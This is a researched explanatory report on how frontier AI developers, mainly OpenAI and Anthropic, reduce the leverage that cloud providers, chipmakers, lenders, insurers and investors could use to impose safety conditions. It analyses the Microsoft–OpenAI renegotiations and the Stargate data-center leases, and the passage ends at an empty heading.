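# How Frontier AI Developers Reduce Their Dependence on Outside Suppliers and Funders

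## What gives suppliers and funders leverage over an AI developer

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current ability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Most of these companies rent computing power (compute), buy chips and electricity, borrow money, sell shares and take out insurance. They therefore depend on third parties, meaning outside companies or funds, that could refuse to deal with them. Some proposals for making AI development safer rely on that possibility. If a cloud company rented machines only to developers that met a safety standard, or a lender made the same standard a condition of a loan, developers would have some reason to meet it even if no law required them to.

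Threatening to withdraw gives a supplier or funder leverage over an AI developer only while the developer needs what it provides. In recent years the largest developers have changed suppliers, built data centers, designed chips and found new sources of money, and any of these moves could weaken the threat. How much they weaken it depends on what the developer was getting, from whom, and how fast it could get the same thing elsewhere.

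### What a developer has to obtain

AI models run on accelerators, chips built to do the huge numbers of simple calculations needed to train and use a model. Nvidia is the leading designer. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) also names AMD and Broadcom, which designs chips jointly with large data-center operators such as Google. The research group Epoch AI also tracks chips from Amazon, Google and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon. Even so, Piyush Akimitsu, an economist who measured each stage of the AI supply chain, puts the top firm's share of accelerators at about 86% (Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*).

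Most chip designers send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. For the most advanced chips, that is usually TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC also does about 90% of advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one working part. The memory comes from three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. All of these manufacturers depend on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.

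Akimitsu compares these stages using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which US antitrust agencies use to measure market concentration. The index is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce that score. Advanced packaging scores 8,100, equivalent to about 1.2 firms. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory placed beside an accelerator, scores 4,174, or about 2.4 firms. Cloud services score 1,410, or about seven firms.

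The chips also need buildings and electricity. Large cloud companies put up most of the buildings, though some developers build their own. Utilities and grid operators supply the electricity, and long waits are a bigger obstacle than these suppliers' market share. A typical new power plant in the United States now waits about five years for permission to connect to the grid, up from less than two in 2008. Akimitsu adds that new transmission lines can take four to eight years to build.

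A developer that does not want to own any of this can rent it from a compute provider. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud as the largest worldwide. Oracle is an important supplier of big AI clusters, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent have strong positions in China. The score of 1,410 probably makes this market look less concentrated than it is, because it measures all cloud revenue rather than installed AI chips. Epoch AI counted the chips and found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google and Meta also train frontier models, so a developer that needs a very large block of machines may end up renting from a competitor.

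AI developers raise outside money from lenders and shareholders. The lenders include banks, bond buyers and private-credit firms, which are investment firms that lend outside the banks and the public bond markets. Chip sellers sometimes lend to their own customers too. A lender has the most leverage before it provides the money, because afterwards it can rely only on the conditions in the loan agreement.

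Shareholders include venture investors, large technology companies, state-owned funds and, once a developer lists on a stock exchange, the public. They may have little say in how the developer is run. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, a company that the co-founders control holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. The non-voting shares belong mainly to "strategic business partners". An outside investor could not outvote the founders to impose a safety condition on Anthropic, and would have to withhold new money instead.

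Insurers, unlike the other suppliers, are already withdrawing. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers preparing to exclude AI risk from their policies. By September, Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS was proposing government measures to build a market for AI insurance in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reported that Anthropic had warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers are able to cover. The company's insurance had also not fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. An insurer can make safety a condition of cover only if it is willing to sell the cover, and Anthropic has shown that a developer can keep operating with large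 gaps in its insurance.

### The proposal to use compute providers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, March 2024) proposes four roles for compute providers. Providers would secure models against theft, record how much compute each customer uses, verify that customers are doing what they say, and enforce the rules by limiting or cutting off access. The proposal is modeled on banking, where governments require banks to identify their customers and stop suspicious payments.

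A provider might refuse to run any training job above a certain size until the developer proved that it had notified the government or obtained approval. It might also take more limited measures, such as slowing a customer down, switching off a single job or imposing a fine. Most of the proposal is about helping to enforce government rules, and it relies on Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. But Heim and colleagues also suggest that providers write safety requirements into their own terms of service and enforce them without waiting for a regulator, which requires no executive order.

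Cloud providers can easily cut off a customer's account, and they already do. Researchers think providers could probably also distinguish a large training run from ordinary use of a finished model, and estimate how many calculations it took, using data they mostly collect anyway. Without access to the customer's code and data, however, providers cannot see what a model was trained on or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. A provider could therefore enforce a rule against training above a certain size without a certificate, but someone else would have to decide which developers qualify for one.

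Heim and colleagues acknowledge a larger gap, which is that some AI companies run their own data centers and would have to enforce the rules against themselves. They want the rules to cover these companies anyway, so that no company can avoid them by calling its usage internal. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) had already suggested requiring large technology companies to monitor and record their own AI compute. For enforcement, the 2024 paper falls back on inspectors, whistleblowers and bank-style regulation. Those may be good ideas, but they are government oversight rather than supplier leverage, since a company cannot credibly threaten to stop supplying itself.

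According to the paper, the same problem arises in a milder form when the provider and developer are separate firms with close financial ties, such as Amazon and Anthropic. Both gain when the developer moves fast, so both have a motive to report falsely.

### How much a threat is worth

Leverage, in the sense that matters here, is the ability to change what a developer does by threatening to withhold something it needs. A developer that cares only about money gives way when

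cost of meeting the demand < (chance the supplier carries out the threat) × (loss per month) × (replacement time in months)

A supplier's leverage depends partly on replacement time, which is how long the developer would need to replace what the supplier had provided. It also depends on how likely the developer thinks the supplier is to cut it off, so a supplier whose threats the developer doesn't believe has no leverage, however much it supplies.

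The developer and all the figures in the table are invented. The developer has revenue of $4 billion a month, and losing a given share of its compute loses it the same share of revenue. The chance of refusal is 25% throughout. The scale is realistic. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, or about $2.7 billion a month.

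| Who threatens to refuse | Share of compute | Loss per month | Replacement time | Expected cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large supplier | 40% | $1.6 billion | 12 months | $4.8 billion |
| One small supplier | 15% | $0.6 billion | 3 months | $0.45 billion |
| Three small suppliers together | 45% | $1.8 billion | 12 months | $5.4 billion |

If a safety standard would delay a new model and cost the developer $1 billion, the developer would accept it from the large supplier but refuse it from the small one. The bottom row assumes that no other provider has enough idle capacity to replace nearly half of the developer's compute, so replacing all three suppliers takes a year. Together, the three can impose twelve times the cost that any one of them could alone. A chokepoint is a stage where the developer cannot quickly work around one refusal, or a few together.

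These figures are upper limits in some ways. Replacement machines would arrive gradually, and if they arrived evenly over the year, the large supplier's $4.8 billion would fall to $2.4 billion. The developer would also stop paying for what it no longer received. More important, it could choose what to switch off. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. A company with that split could lose 40% of its compute and, if the machines were interchangeable, keep every paying customer by cutting research, though its next model would be weaker. The figures could also be too low, because many of Anthropic's customers can leave with little or no notice, and those who leave during a shortage may not come back when it ends.

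The formula leaves out how much the developer pays the supplier, and Akimitsu explains why it should. If an input makes up a small fraction of a product's cost, even a steep price rise hardly changes the total, but losing the input stops production. His example is gallium, a metal that accounts for a negligible part of a chip's cost. China produces about 99% of the world's supply, and in 2024 it banned gallium exports to the United States.

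Replacement time is the hardest of the terms to estimate because a data center can be under contract long before it is running. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguished contracted capacity from capacity that already has power and permits. A developer with contracts with ten replacement suppliers may still have to wait for a grid connection.

### Why a supplier might not refuse

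Developers know that suppliers also stand to lose money by refusing to serve them. According to Kahn, Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, including at least $389.9 billion from Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. A provider that cut Anthropic off would risk losing its share of that spending.

Some suppliers also own part of the developer, so a refusal to supply it could reduce the value of their stake as well as lose them rent. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) estimated Amazon's stake in Anthropic at roughly $135 billion to $160 billion and Google's at about 14% of the company. If a refusal cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, Amazon would lose $13.5 billion or more on paper, before counting lost rent. Amazon seems unlikely to do that over a safety dispute unless it thought the alternative would cost it even more.

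Suppliers' leverage also depends on market conditions. When compute is scarce, a provider can rent the same machines to another customer within weeks, while the developer struggles to find replacements. In a glut, the reverse is true. Suppliers have the most leverage in a shortage, which is also when developers have the strongest reason to build their own capacity.

A supplier has less leverage when rivals can replace it. The cloud market has the equivalent of seven equal firms, so if one provider refuses a developer, another can take the sale, unless the first supplied more than anyone else could replace, as Microsoft once did for OpenAI. TSMC doesn't face that kind of competition, but it often sells to a chip designer, who sells to a cloud company, who rents to the developer. To cut off one developer, TSMC would have to control where every chip ends up. Heim and colleagues prefer to work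 through compute providers partly because rented compute allows more specific and flexible control than restrictions on physical chips. Cloud providers are therefore best placed to single out one developer, but they also have the most competitors.

### The hold-up problem

Companies worried about powerful suppliers long before anyone proposed using suppliers to make AI safer. Economists call this the hold-up problem. One side of a deal makes an investment that would be worth much less without the other side, which then uses that dependence to demand better terms.

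Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, illustrate this leverage with a printing press. The owner installs the press for a publisher who has agreed to pay $5,500 a day. The press costs the owner $4,000 a day in investment and $1,500 a day to run, so the owner just breaks even. The next-best customer would pay only $3,500 a day. Once the press is in place, the publisher can claim that business is bad and push the price down by nearly $2,000, to just over $3,500, and the owner will still do better by accepting than by switching customers.

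The press owner also has leverage over the newspaper, which has to come out the next day. If no other press is available, the owner can invent a breakdown or a maintenance bill and demand more than $5,500, and going to court would take far too long to help. Klein and colleagues use this to explain why newspapers generally owned their presses in the 1970s while book publishers generally did not. A book publisher has time to switch to another press and can use any in the country.

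The economist Oliver Williamson observed that a buyer who could choose among many bidders before signing a contract may have only one or two to choose from afterwards. A developer that has tuned its software to one provider's chips may find it hard to switch. The provider can also become dependent if it has built a data center to suit that developer, because it may struggle to find another customer for it.

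The usual remedy is vertical integration, in which the company takes over a stage of supply it used to buy from others. Klein and colleagues predict more of it as investments become more specialized, because the cost of contracts that prevent hold-up then rises faster than the cost of ownership. Later theorists added that an asset's owner holds every right over it that the contract doesn't mention. They also argued that the side giving up those rights performs less well as a result, so integration has a drawback even when it succeeds.

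Fear of a rent increase is enough reason for a developer to build its own data center, even if it isn't trying to avoid anyone's safety standard. The supplier it leaves loses its leverage in either case.

### Four ways out

Owning a stage of the supply chain is the most complete way to stop depending on a particular supplier, but also the slowest. A developer with its own data center no longer needs a landlord, but it must deal directly with the chip seller, the builder and the electric utility. Some of these suppliers have fewer competitors than the landlord did.

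Spreading purchases over several suppliers is quicker. In the invented example, a supplier with 15% of compute poses a threat of $0.45 billion, compared with $4.8 billion for one with 40%, because the loss is smaller and replacement takes less time. Spreading purchases costs money because the company has to pay for standby capacity it would not otherwise want. The Morningstar analyst credits Anthropic with more room for error than a smaller lab because Anthropic deliberately buys from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others. Using several suppliers does not reduce dependence on a stage they all share, such as the foundry.

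Splitting one training run among several providers is also a poor way to hide it. Heim and colleagues considered a developer that does this to keep each provider's share below the reporting threshold. A new generation of models typically takes about ten times the compute of the last, so if the threshold were just above current models, the developer would need more than ten providers, and few companies can supply compute on that scale. Placing separate projects with separate providers is much easier, and it is enough to weaken each provider's bargaining position even if they all know who the customer is.

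A developer with a long-term contract still depends on its supplier, but the supplier would breach the contract by refusing to supply it. This makes the supplier less likely to carry out a threat to refuse, but doesn't rule it out. Klein and colleagues note that nearly three years after the American company Westinghouse cancelled its contracts to supply uranium, the lawsuits were still open. A contract also binds the customer. Anthropic must pay much of its $475 billion in compute commitments whether or not it uses the compute, and the total is as much as $750 billion if leases on chips are included. A supplier that wants a safety condition has the most leverage before signing, because a condition in the contract binds the developer for years and the supplier has little power to add one later.

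The remaining way for a developer to weaken this leverage is to find a supplier or funder that sets no safety conditions, such as a rival cloud company, a fund with other priorities, or a provider in another country. If one is ready to step in, the developer can switch almost immediately, and the original supplier's threat loses nearly all its force. Heim and colleagues worry that the same could happen between countries, with strict rules in one driving customers to another. They discuss giving countries advanced chips only if they join the oversight scheme, but this would work only as long as the United States and its partners kept their lead in chipmaking, and every refusal gives the excluded side a reason to develop a substitute. The new supplier may also want something in return, since a state-owned fund or a foreign chipmaker can have a government behind it with its own conditions unrelated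 to safety.

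## OpenAI and Microsoft: from one exclusive supplier to many

In 2019 Microsoft became the exclusive cloud provider of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Over the next four years it invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and gained rights to its technology. Microsoft was better placed than any other supplier to impose a safety condition on a frontier developer in those years. Between January 2025 and April 2026, it gave up its exclusive position in three steps, each agreed with OpenAI.

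### What Microsoft held

OpenAI started as a nonprofit lab and later added a for-profit arm overseen by the nonprofit's board. In July 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion and become its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI needed a lot of money for computing power but thought that building a product to earn it would change its focus. It planned instead to license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling it. SiliconANGLE (2019) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said most of the $1 billion would go on computing power. Microsoft could therefore expect to get much of its investment back as cloud revenue.

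OpenAI also agreed to move its existing services to Azure, Microsoft's cloud (Microsoft, 2019). In return for its investment, Microsoft got a minority stake in the for-profit arm and the right to a seat on the nonprofit's board, though it had not taken the seat when Fortune asked (Fortune, 2019). Microsoft invested another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023 (Quartz, 2026). When it announced the 2023 investment, Microsoft said Azure would run all of OpenAI's work across research, products and the API, which lets other companies build OpenAI's models into their own software (Microsoft, 2023).

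Microsoft came to depend on OpenAI too. Much of the evidence comes from a spring 2026 trial in which Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, accused Altman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit's mission. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the company could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, so it diverted scarce machines from its own AI teams. He said this meant "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", according to GeekWire. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a $92 billion return on its $13 billion investment. Cutting OpenAI off would have put that return at risk, along with the Microsoft products that used OpenAI's models.

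### The Deployment Safety Board

*Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, written for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, describes a Deployment Safety Board that Microsoft ran with OpenAI under procedures dating from 2021. The companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before anyone released a model or built it into a product. Staff documented for the board how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. The board reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4, and Microsoft then reviewed each product separately.

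This review is fairly close to proposals for using suppliers to make AI safer, since a supplier helped decide whether a model was ready for release. However, it covered release but not training, and Microsoft mentions no penalty for skipping it in its description of the process.

In a June 2024 New York Times report, carried by the NZ Herald, former OpenAI governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. He had heard that it did so without the safety board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed that this version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo said the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely toward users, and did nothing to stop a wider rollout. A Microsoft spokesman disputed this at the time, saying that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models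 and that a predecessor of the board had approved the first release based on GPT-4, in early 2023. Microsoft had earlier told Semafor that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 using "earlier models", but that statement does not establish which models it added later.

Other accounts support Kokotajlo. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified in May 2026 that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India before the board evaluated it, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey's book, also says that Microsoft tested GPT-4 there without approval. The test probably happened, but Kokotajlo was repeating what colleagues had told him, and the other accounts could have come from the same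 people.

The safety board doesn't seem to have approved everything submitted to it. According to Hagey, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Kokotajlo complained that safety procedures like this one rarely slowed anything down.

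Microsoft was also not always the more cautious partner, and a supplier in a hurry to sell a developer's model is badly placed to hold the developer back. OpenAI warned Microsoft that the early model behind Bing's chatbot gave inaccurate or bizarre answers, but Microsoft launched the chatbot anyway, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*.

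### November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, quit in protest. Early on Monday, Nadella announced that Microsoft was hiring both men to lead a new AI research team and remained committed to its partnership with OpenAI (Robison, 2023). *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella later acknowledged in court that he had offered to pay up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 800 employees signed a letter calling for the board to resign and for Altman to return, Good Morning America reported. Altman returned as chief executive four days after his dismissal.

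There is little evidence that this was a case of a safety-minded board losing to a commercial partner. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust between the board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. A committee of the new board commissioned the review and had good reason to want the matter closed. However, Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who voted for the dismissal, gave testimony broadly consistent with the finding. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said in testimony reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026), which also listed resistance to oversight, lies, and concerns raised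 by OpenAI's senior leaders.

Safety played some part in this. Two of the misstatements or omissions by Altman that Hagey reports concerned the Deployment Safety Board, and McCauley doubted that the directors could oversee the company at a time when the stakes for AI safety were rising. But a board that cannot rely on what its chief executive says has a reason to dismiss him, whether or not the subject is safety.

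Nadella's stated motives were commercial. According to Courthouse News, he testified that he feared a mass departure of staff and wanted to reassure Microsoft's customers that their services would continue, and to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a rival company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. He denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. Jones (2023) reported the same Monday, in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*, that Nadella had also said publicly that OpenAI's governance had to change.

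By Tuesday Altman was texting Microsoft's executives about who should sit on the new board. A trial exhibit described by GeekWire includes the names. Nadella objected to two candidates, a former head of Google's cloud business and a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board the following March. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers was too risky, but Summers joined anyway. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that OpenAI's board could have ignored his suggestions. When asked why he hadn't proposed anyone with a safety background, Nadella said he didn't think safety was the problem.

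Microsoft had no formal role in governing OpenAI, yet it could exert this pressure without threatening to cut off OpenAI's computing power. It had the computing power and money to employ anyone who left, which made the employees' threat to leave much more believable. Microsoft would probably have made the same offer of jobs if the board had dismissed Altman on safety grounds.

### Three renegotiations

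OpenAI's exclusive dependence on Azure for computing power ended in 2025, in two steps about nine months apart. On January 21, Microsoft (2025) announced that it was giving up exclusivity on new capacity in return for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to give Microsoft the chance to supply any new capacity before buying it elsewhere. Microsoft also "approved" OpenAI's plans to build additional capacity, mainly for research and training. OpenAI made a large new commitment to buy from Azure, and Microsoft remained the only cloud company that could offer OpenAI's API. The announcement came alongside Stargate, OpenAI's data-center venture with SoftBank and Oracle.

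On October 28, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had given up the right of first refusal. As part of the same agreement, Microsoft supported OpenAI's plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. The agreement left Microsoft with a stake of about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion, and rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032.

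Microsoft's exclusive rights were to last until OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do whatever a human can. The October agreement also required an independent panel of experts to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, so OpenAI could no longer end those rights on its own.

Microsoft had a practical reason to let other companies supply OpenAI's computing. OpenAI had by then committed to $1.4 trillion of infrastructure spending and hoped eventually to add $1 trillion a year, far more than Microsoft would want to finance, according to Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* (2025). As the exclusive supplier, Microsoft would have had to either finance that spending or limit the growth of a company it owned more than a quarter of.

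Microsoft still had the exclusive right to sell OpenAI's API, and OpenAI soon tested that right. In February 2026, Amazon promised to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI in turn added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business, according to index.vn. The Financial Times reported in March that Microsoft had considered suing over the deal, according to EcomCrew's *Microsoft Drops Exclusive Rights to OpenAI, Clearing Path for Amazon and Google*.

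The two companies settled instead. On April 27, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider, and that Microsoft's license, which still runs to 2032, was no longer exclusive. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling OpenAI's products. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its own revenue until 2030, whether or not OpenAI reaches AGI, up to a total that The Information put at $38 billion. The next day, Amazon said it would offer OpenAI's models to its customers, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity* (2026).

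OpenAI did not own a large data center during any of these events. It negotiated its way out of an exclusive contract, and other companies were ready to supply it. A supplier's hold on a developer starts to weaken as soon as the developer is free to order from someone else, even though the machines arrive after the contracts are signed.

Microsoft had leverage because OpenAI needed its consent and gave something in return each time. Microsoft asked for cloud purchases, longer technology rights and better financial terms. The October announcement says that Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI come with "appropriate safety guardrails", but it doesn't define them, and they apply only to Microsoft's rights, not to OpenAI's supply of computing power. Anyone relying on a supplier's exclusive position to enforce a safety standard has to consider that the supplier can sell that position.

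### What Microsoft could still withhold

As of late 2026, Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner under the April agreement, and a major shareholder. OpenAI's products launch first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them. Someone who still believes that suppliers have leverage could fairly argue that the two companies have replaced one tie with several.

The Azure contract is the best place for a safety condition. If the $1.4 trillion that OpenAI had committed by October 2025 included the $250 billion for Azure, Microsoft's share was about 18%, closer to the small supplier's share in the invented example above than to the large one's. Losing that much capacity would still hurt OpenAI, especially while computing power is scarce. But the published terms include no safety condition on the purchases, so Microsoft would probably have to wait to ask for one until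 OpenAI next wants more capacity, and OpenAI could then buy from Amazon or Oracle instead.

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI gives it less leverage. Microsoft can decline to invest again, but OpenAI has found other investors. Any refusal that harmed OpenAI would also cost Microsoft money because it owns so much of the company, as with Amazon and Anthropic. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue has the same effect, at least until the payments reach the cap.

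The technology rights, by contrast, make it easier for Microsoft to refuse. Its license runs until 2032, so it could fall out with OpenAI over safety and still have models to sell, though it would need to maintain the partnership to benefit fully from new ones. The license does not let Microsoft stop OpenAI from training or releasing anything.

Microsoft can also decline to sell a model that fails Microsoft's review. But customers could get the API directly from OpenAI even when Microsoft was the only cloud company that could offer it, and they can now also buy it from Amazon.

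## Stargate: from planned ownership to leases

On January 21, 2025, OpenAI and three partners announced Stargate, a company that would spend $500 billion over four years on data centers for OpenAI. OpenAI would own part of the company. The same day, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity. Nearly two years later, OpenAI has signed very large leases and bought land in Georgia, but it does not own a large working data center.

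### The joint venture

OpenAI and its partners Oracle, the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, and the Abu Dhabi investment fund MGX all agreed to put equity into Stargate. According to SoftBank's *Announcing The Stargate Project*, SoftBank had financial responsibility, OpenAI had operational responsibility, and SoftBank's Masayoshi Son was chairman. The partners promised to start spending the first $100 billion immediately.

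If this had worked, OpenAI would have run data centers that it partly owned, and no cloud company could have cut off its access to them. It would instead have depended on SoftBank to raise the money.

By September 2025 the partners were using the name Stargate more broadly. In a joint release with OpenAI and Oracle, SoftBank (2025) called it OpenAI's "overarching AI infrastructure platform" and counted projects with CoreWeave, a specialist compute provider, toward its total. The three companies also announced five new sites, which brought planned capacity to nearly 7 gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is enough for nearly a million homes (Goldman, 2025). OpenAI would develop two of the sites with SoftBank and three with Oracle. The Oracle sites expanded a July agreement for up to 4.5 GW, worth more than $300 billion over five years. Oracle had joined Stargate as a co-investor and was now one of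 OpenAI's largest suppliers.

### Who could cut off Abilene

The Stargate company did not own the first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas. In *The Stargate Data Center Layer Cake*, Siegler worked out the ownership from May 2025 reporting by the Financial Times and The Information. Crusoe, a data center developer, was putting up eight buildings there and owned the site with the asset manager Blue Owl and an investment fund, Primary Digital Infrastructure. The owners had raised about $15 billion, most of it from JPMorgan, and Stargate had invested nothing in the site. Oracle had leased it for 15 years and planned to fill it with Nvidia chips and rent the computing power to OpenAI.

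The table lists what each company contributed and how it could cut off supply. The last column is inferred from the type of contract, because the contracts are private.

| Layer | Company | What it put in | How it could stop supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Power companies | Up to 1.2 GW | Cut off the whole site |
| Buildings | Crusoe, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure | About $5 billion in cash, mainly from Crusoe and Blue Owl | Hold back unfinished buildings, or end Oracle's lease if Oracle broke its terms |
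| Loans | JPMorgan | $9.6 billion | Refuse to lend more, or take over the site after a default |
| Chips | Nvidia | About 400,000 chips, sold for roughly $40 billion | Refuse to sell the next generation |
| Lease and operation | Oracle | A 15-year lease and the price of the chips | Switch off OpenAI's access |

Oracle runs the machines, so it could close OpenAI's account without shutting down the building. No other company in the table could cut off OpenAI without also cutting off Oracle. Oracle is Crusoe's tenant, so Crusoe would have to cut off a company that had done nothing wrong. A power company would have the same problem, and utilities generally have to serve any customer that pays.

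JPMorgan lent $2.3 billion for the first phase and another $7.1 billion in May 2025 to finish the site. JPMorgan's last good chance to ask for a safety condition was before the second loan, when most of the buildings were still unfunded. Nvidia is in a similar position because it can't take back chips it has sold.

Oracle had also invested far more in the site than the landlords had, since the chips cost almost three times as much as the buildings. By September 2026 it had handed over six of the eight buildings, or 75% of the capacity. *甲骨文电话会* (龙), a Chinese report on Oracle's call with investors, also quotes Oracle's chief executive, Clay Magouyrk, as saying that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra at Abilene. A refusal there would therefore have disrupted the training of OpenAI's best models, which is the work that safety proposals are mostly meant to influence.

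### Why OpenAI didn't own its data centers

OpenAI tried to own its data centers. After the Stargate announcement, its employees searched the country for sites that could each support 800 megawatts to 1.2 gigawatts. Executives discussed turning Stargate into a separate company that would build data centers and lease them back to OpenAI. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*, citing reporting by The Information, the plan failed because borrowing was too expensive. OpenAI would have paid a large premium to borrow on its own, and lenders offered much better terms when a more creditworthy tenant, such as Oracle, signed the lease.

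Lenders to a data center expect to be repaid from the rent, so they want a tenant that will still be paying many years later. OpenAI had never made a profit, and some analysts thought it could run out of cash by mid-2027. Each extra percentage point of interest on $10 billion of debt costs $100 million a year, and OpenAI wanted data centers costing many times $10 billion. Its investors also balked at the upfront cost, according to Tom's Hardware's *Stargate AI data centers for OpenAI reportedly delayed by squabbles between partners*.

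Sam Altman gave reporters a related explanation in September 2025. He said that chips make up a huge share of a data center's cost, while OpenAI's revenue comes in over the months that customers use the chips. Goldman quotes him as wanting to "pay as we go".

The move to leases is probably the clearest example in Stargate of funders changing what a developer did. OpenAI would have preferred to own and operate all its data centers, according to The Information, but gave that up because of the price of credit. The lenders didn't have to make threats or coordinate, because they were all worried about being repaid. But a lender worried about safety would need other lenders to share that worry, or OpenAI could borrow from them instead.

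The partners also disagreed about control. OpenAI hoped that a 1 GW site in Milam County, Texas, would be the first data center it built for itself, but SoftBank wanted to develop and own it. OpenAI's team flew to Japan several times in September and October 2025 to negotiate with Son. Under the compromise they announced on January 9, 2026, OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million in SB Energy, a SoftBank company that develops data centers and power plants. SB Energy would build and own the Milam site, and OpenAI would design it and take a long lease.

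OpenAI controls much of the design, including how the chips are grouped and connected, the cooling, the racks and the power equipment. This control helps OpenAI technically. It may also help in a dispute, because SB Energy could find it harder to rent a building designed for OpenAI to anyone else, although as the landlord it could still lock OpenAI out.

### The retreat of early 2026

In September 2025, OpenAI and Oracle announced a 600-megawatt expansion of the original 1.2-gigawatt Abilene project on a neighboring site. They dropped the plan in March 2026.

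In April the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had "in practice" abandoned the joint venture in favor of large separate deals with Oracle and others. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers* relays the report, including a comment from someone involved that the company had "sidelined first-party data centres". OpenAI replied that Stargate was an umbrella term for its computing strategy. That is consistent with how the partners had used the name since September, but in January 2025 they had announced Stargate as a company with shareholders and a chairman.

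OpenAI also paused a planned British data center that month, blaming regulation and energy costs. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, disagreed, telling the Financial Times that only OpenAI's financing environment had changed since it made the commitment. Narayan had an interest in defending British regulation, but his explanation fits the situation in the United States, where lenders had been reluctant to rely on OpenAI's credit well before the pause.

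In Narvik, Norway, Microsoft took over the lease that OpenAI had planned to sign with the British developer Nscale. One source told the Financial Times that they preferred Microsoft as a tenant because it was "more creditworthy". OpenAI had spent more than a year negotiating its way out of dependence on Microsoft, but it would now rent computing power at the site from Microsoft.

### The Ohio lease

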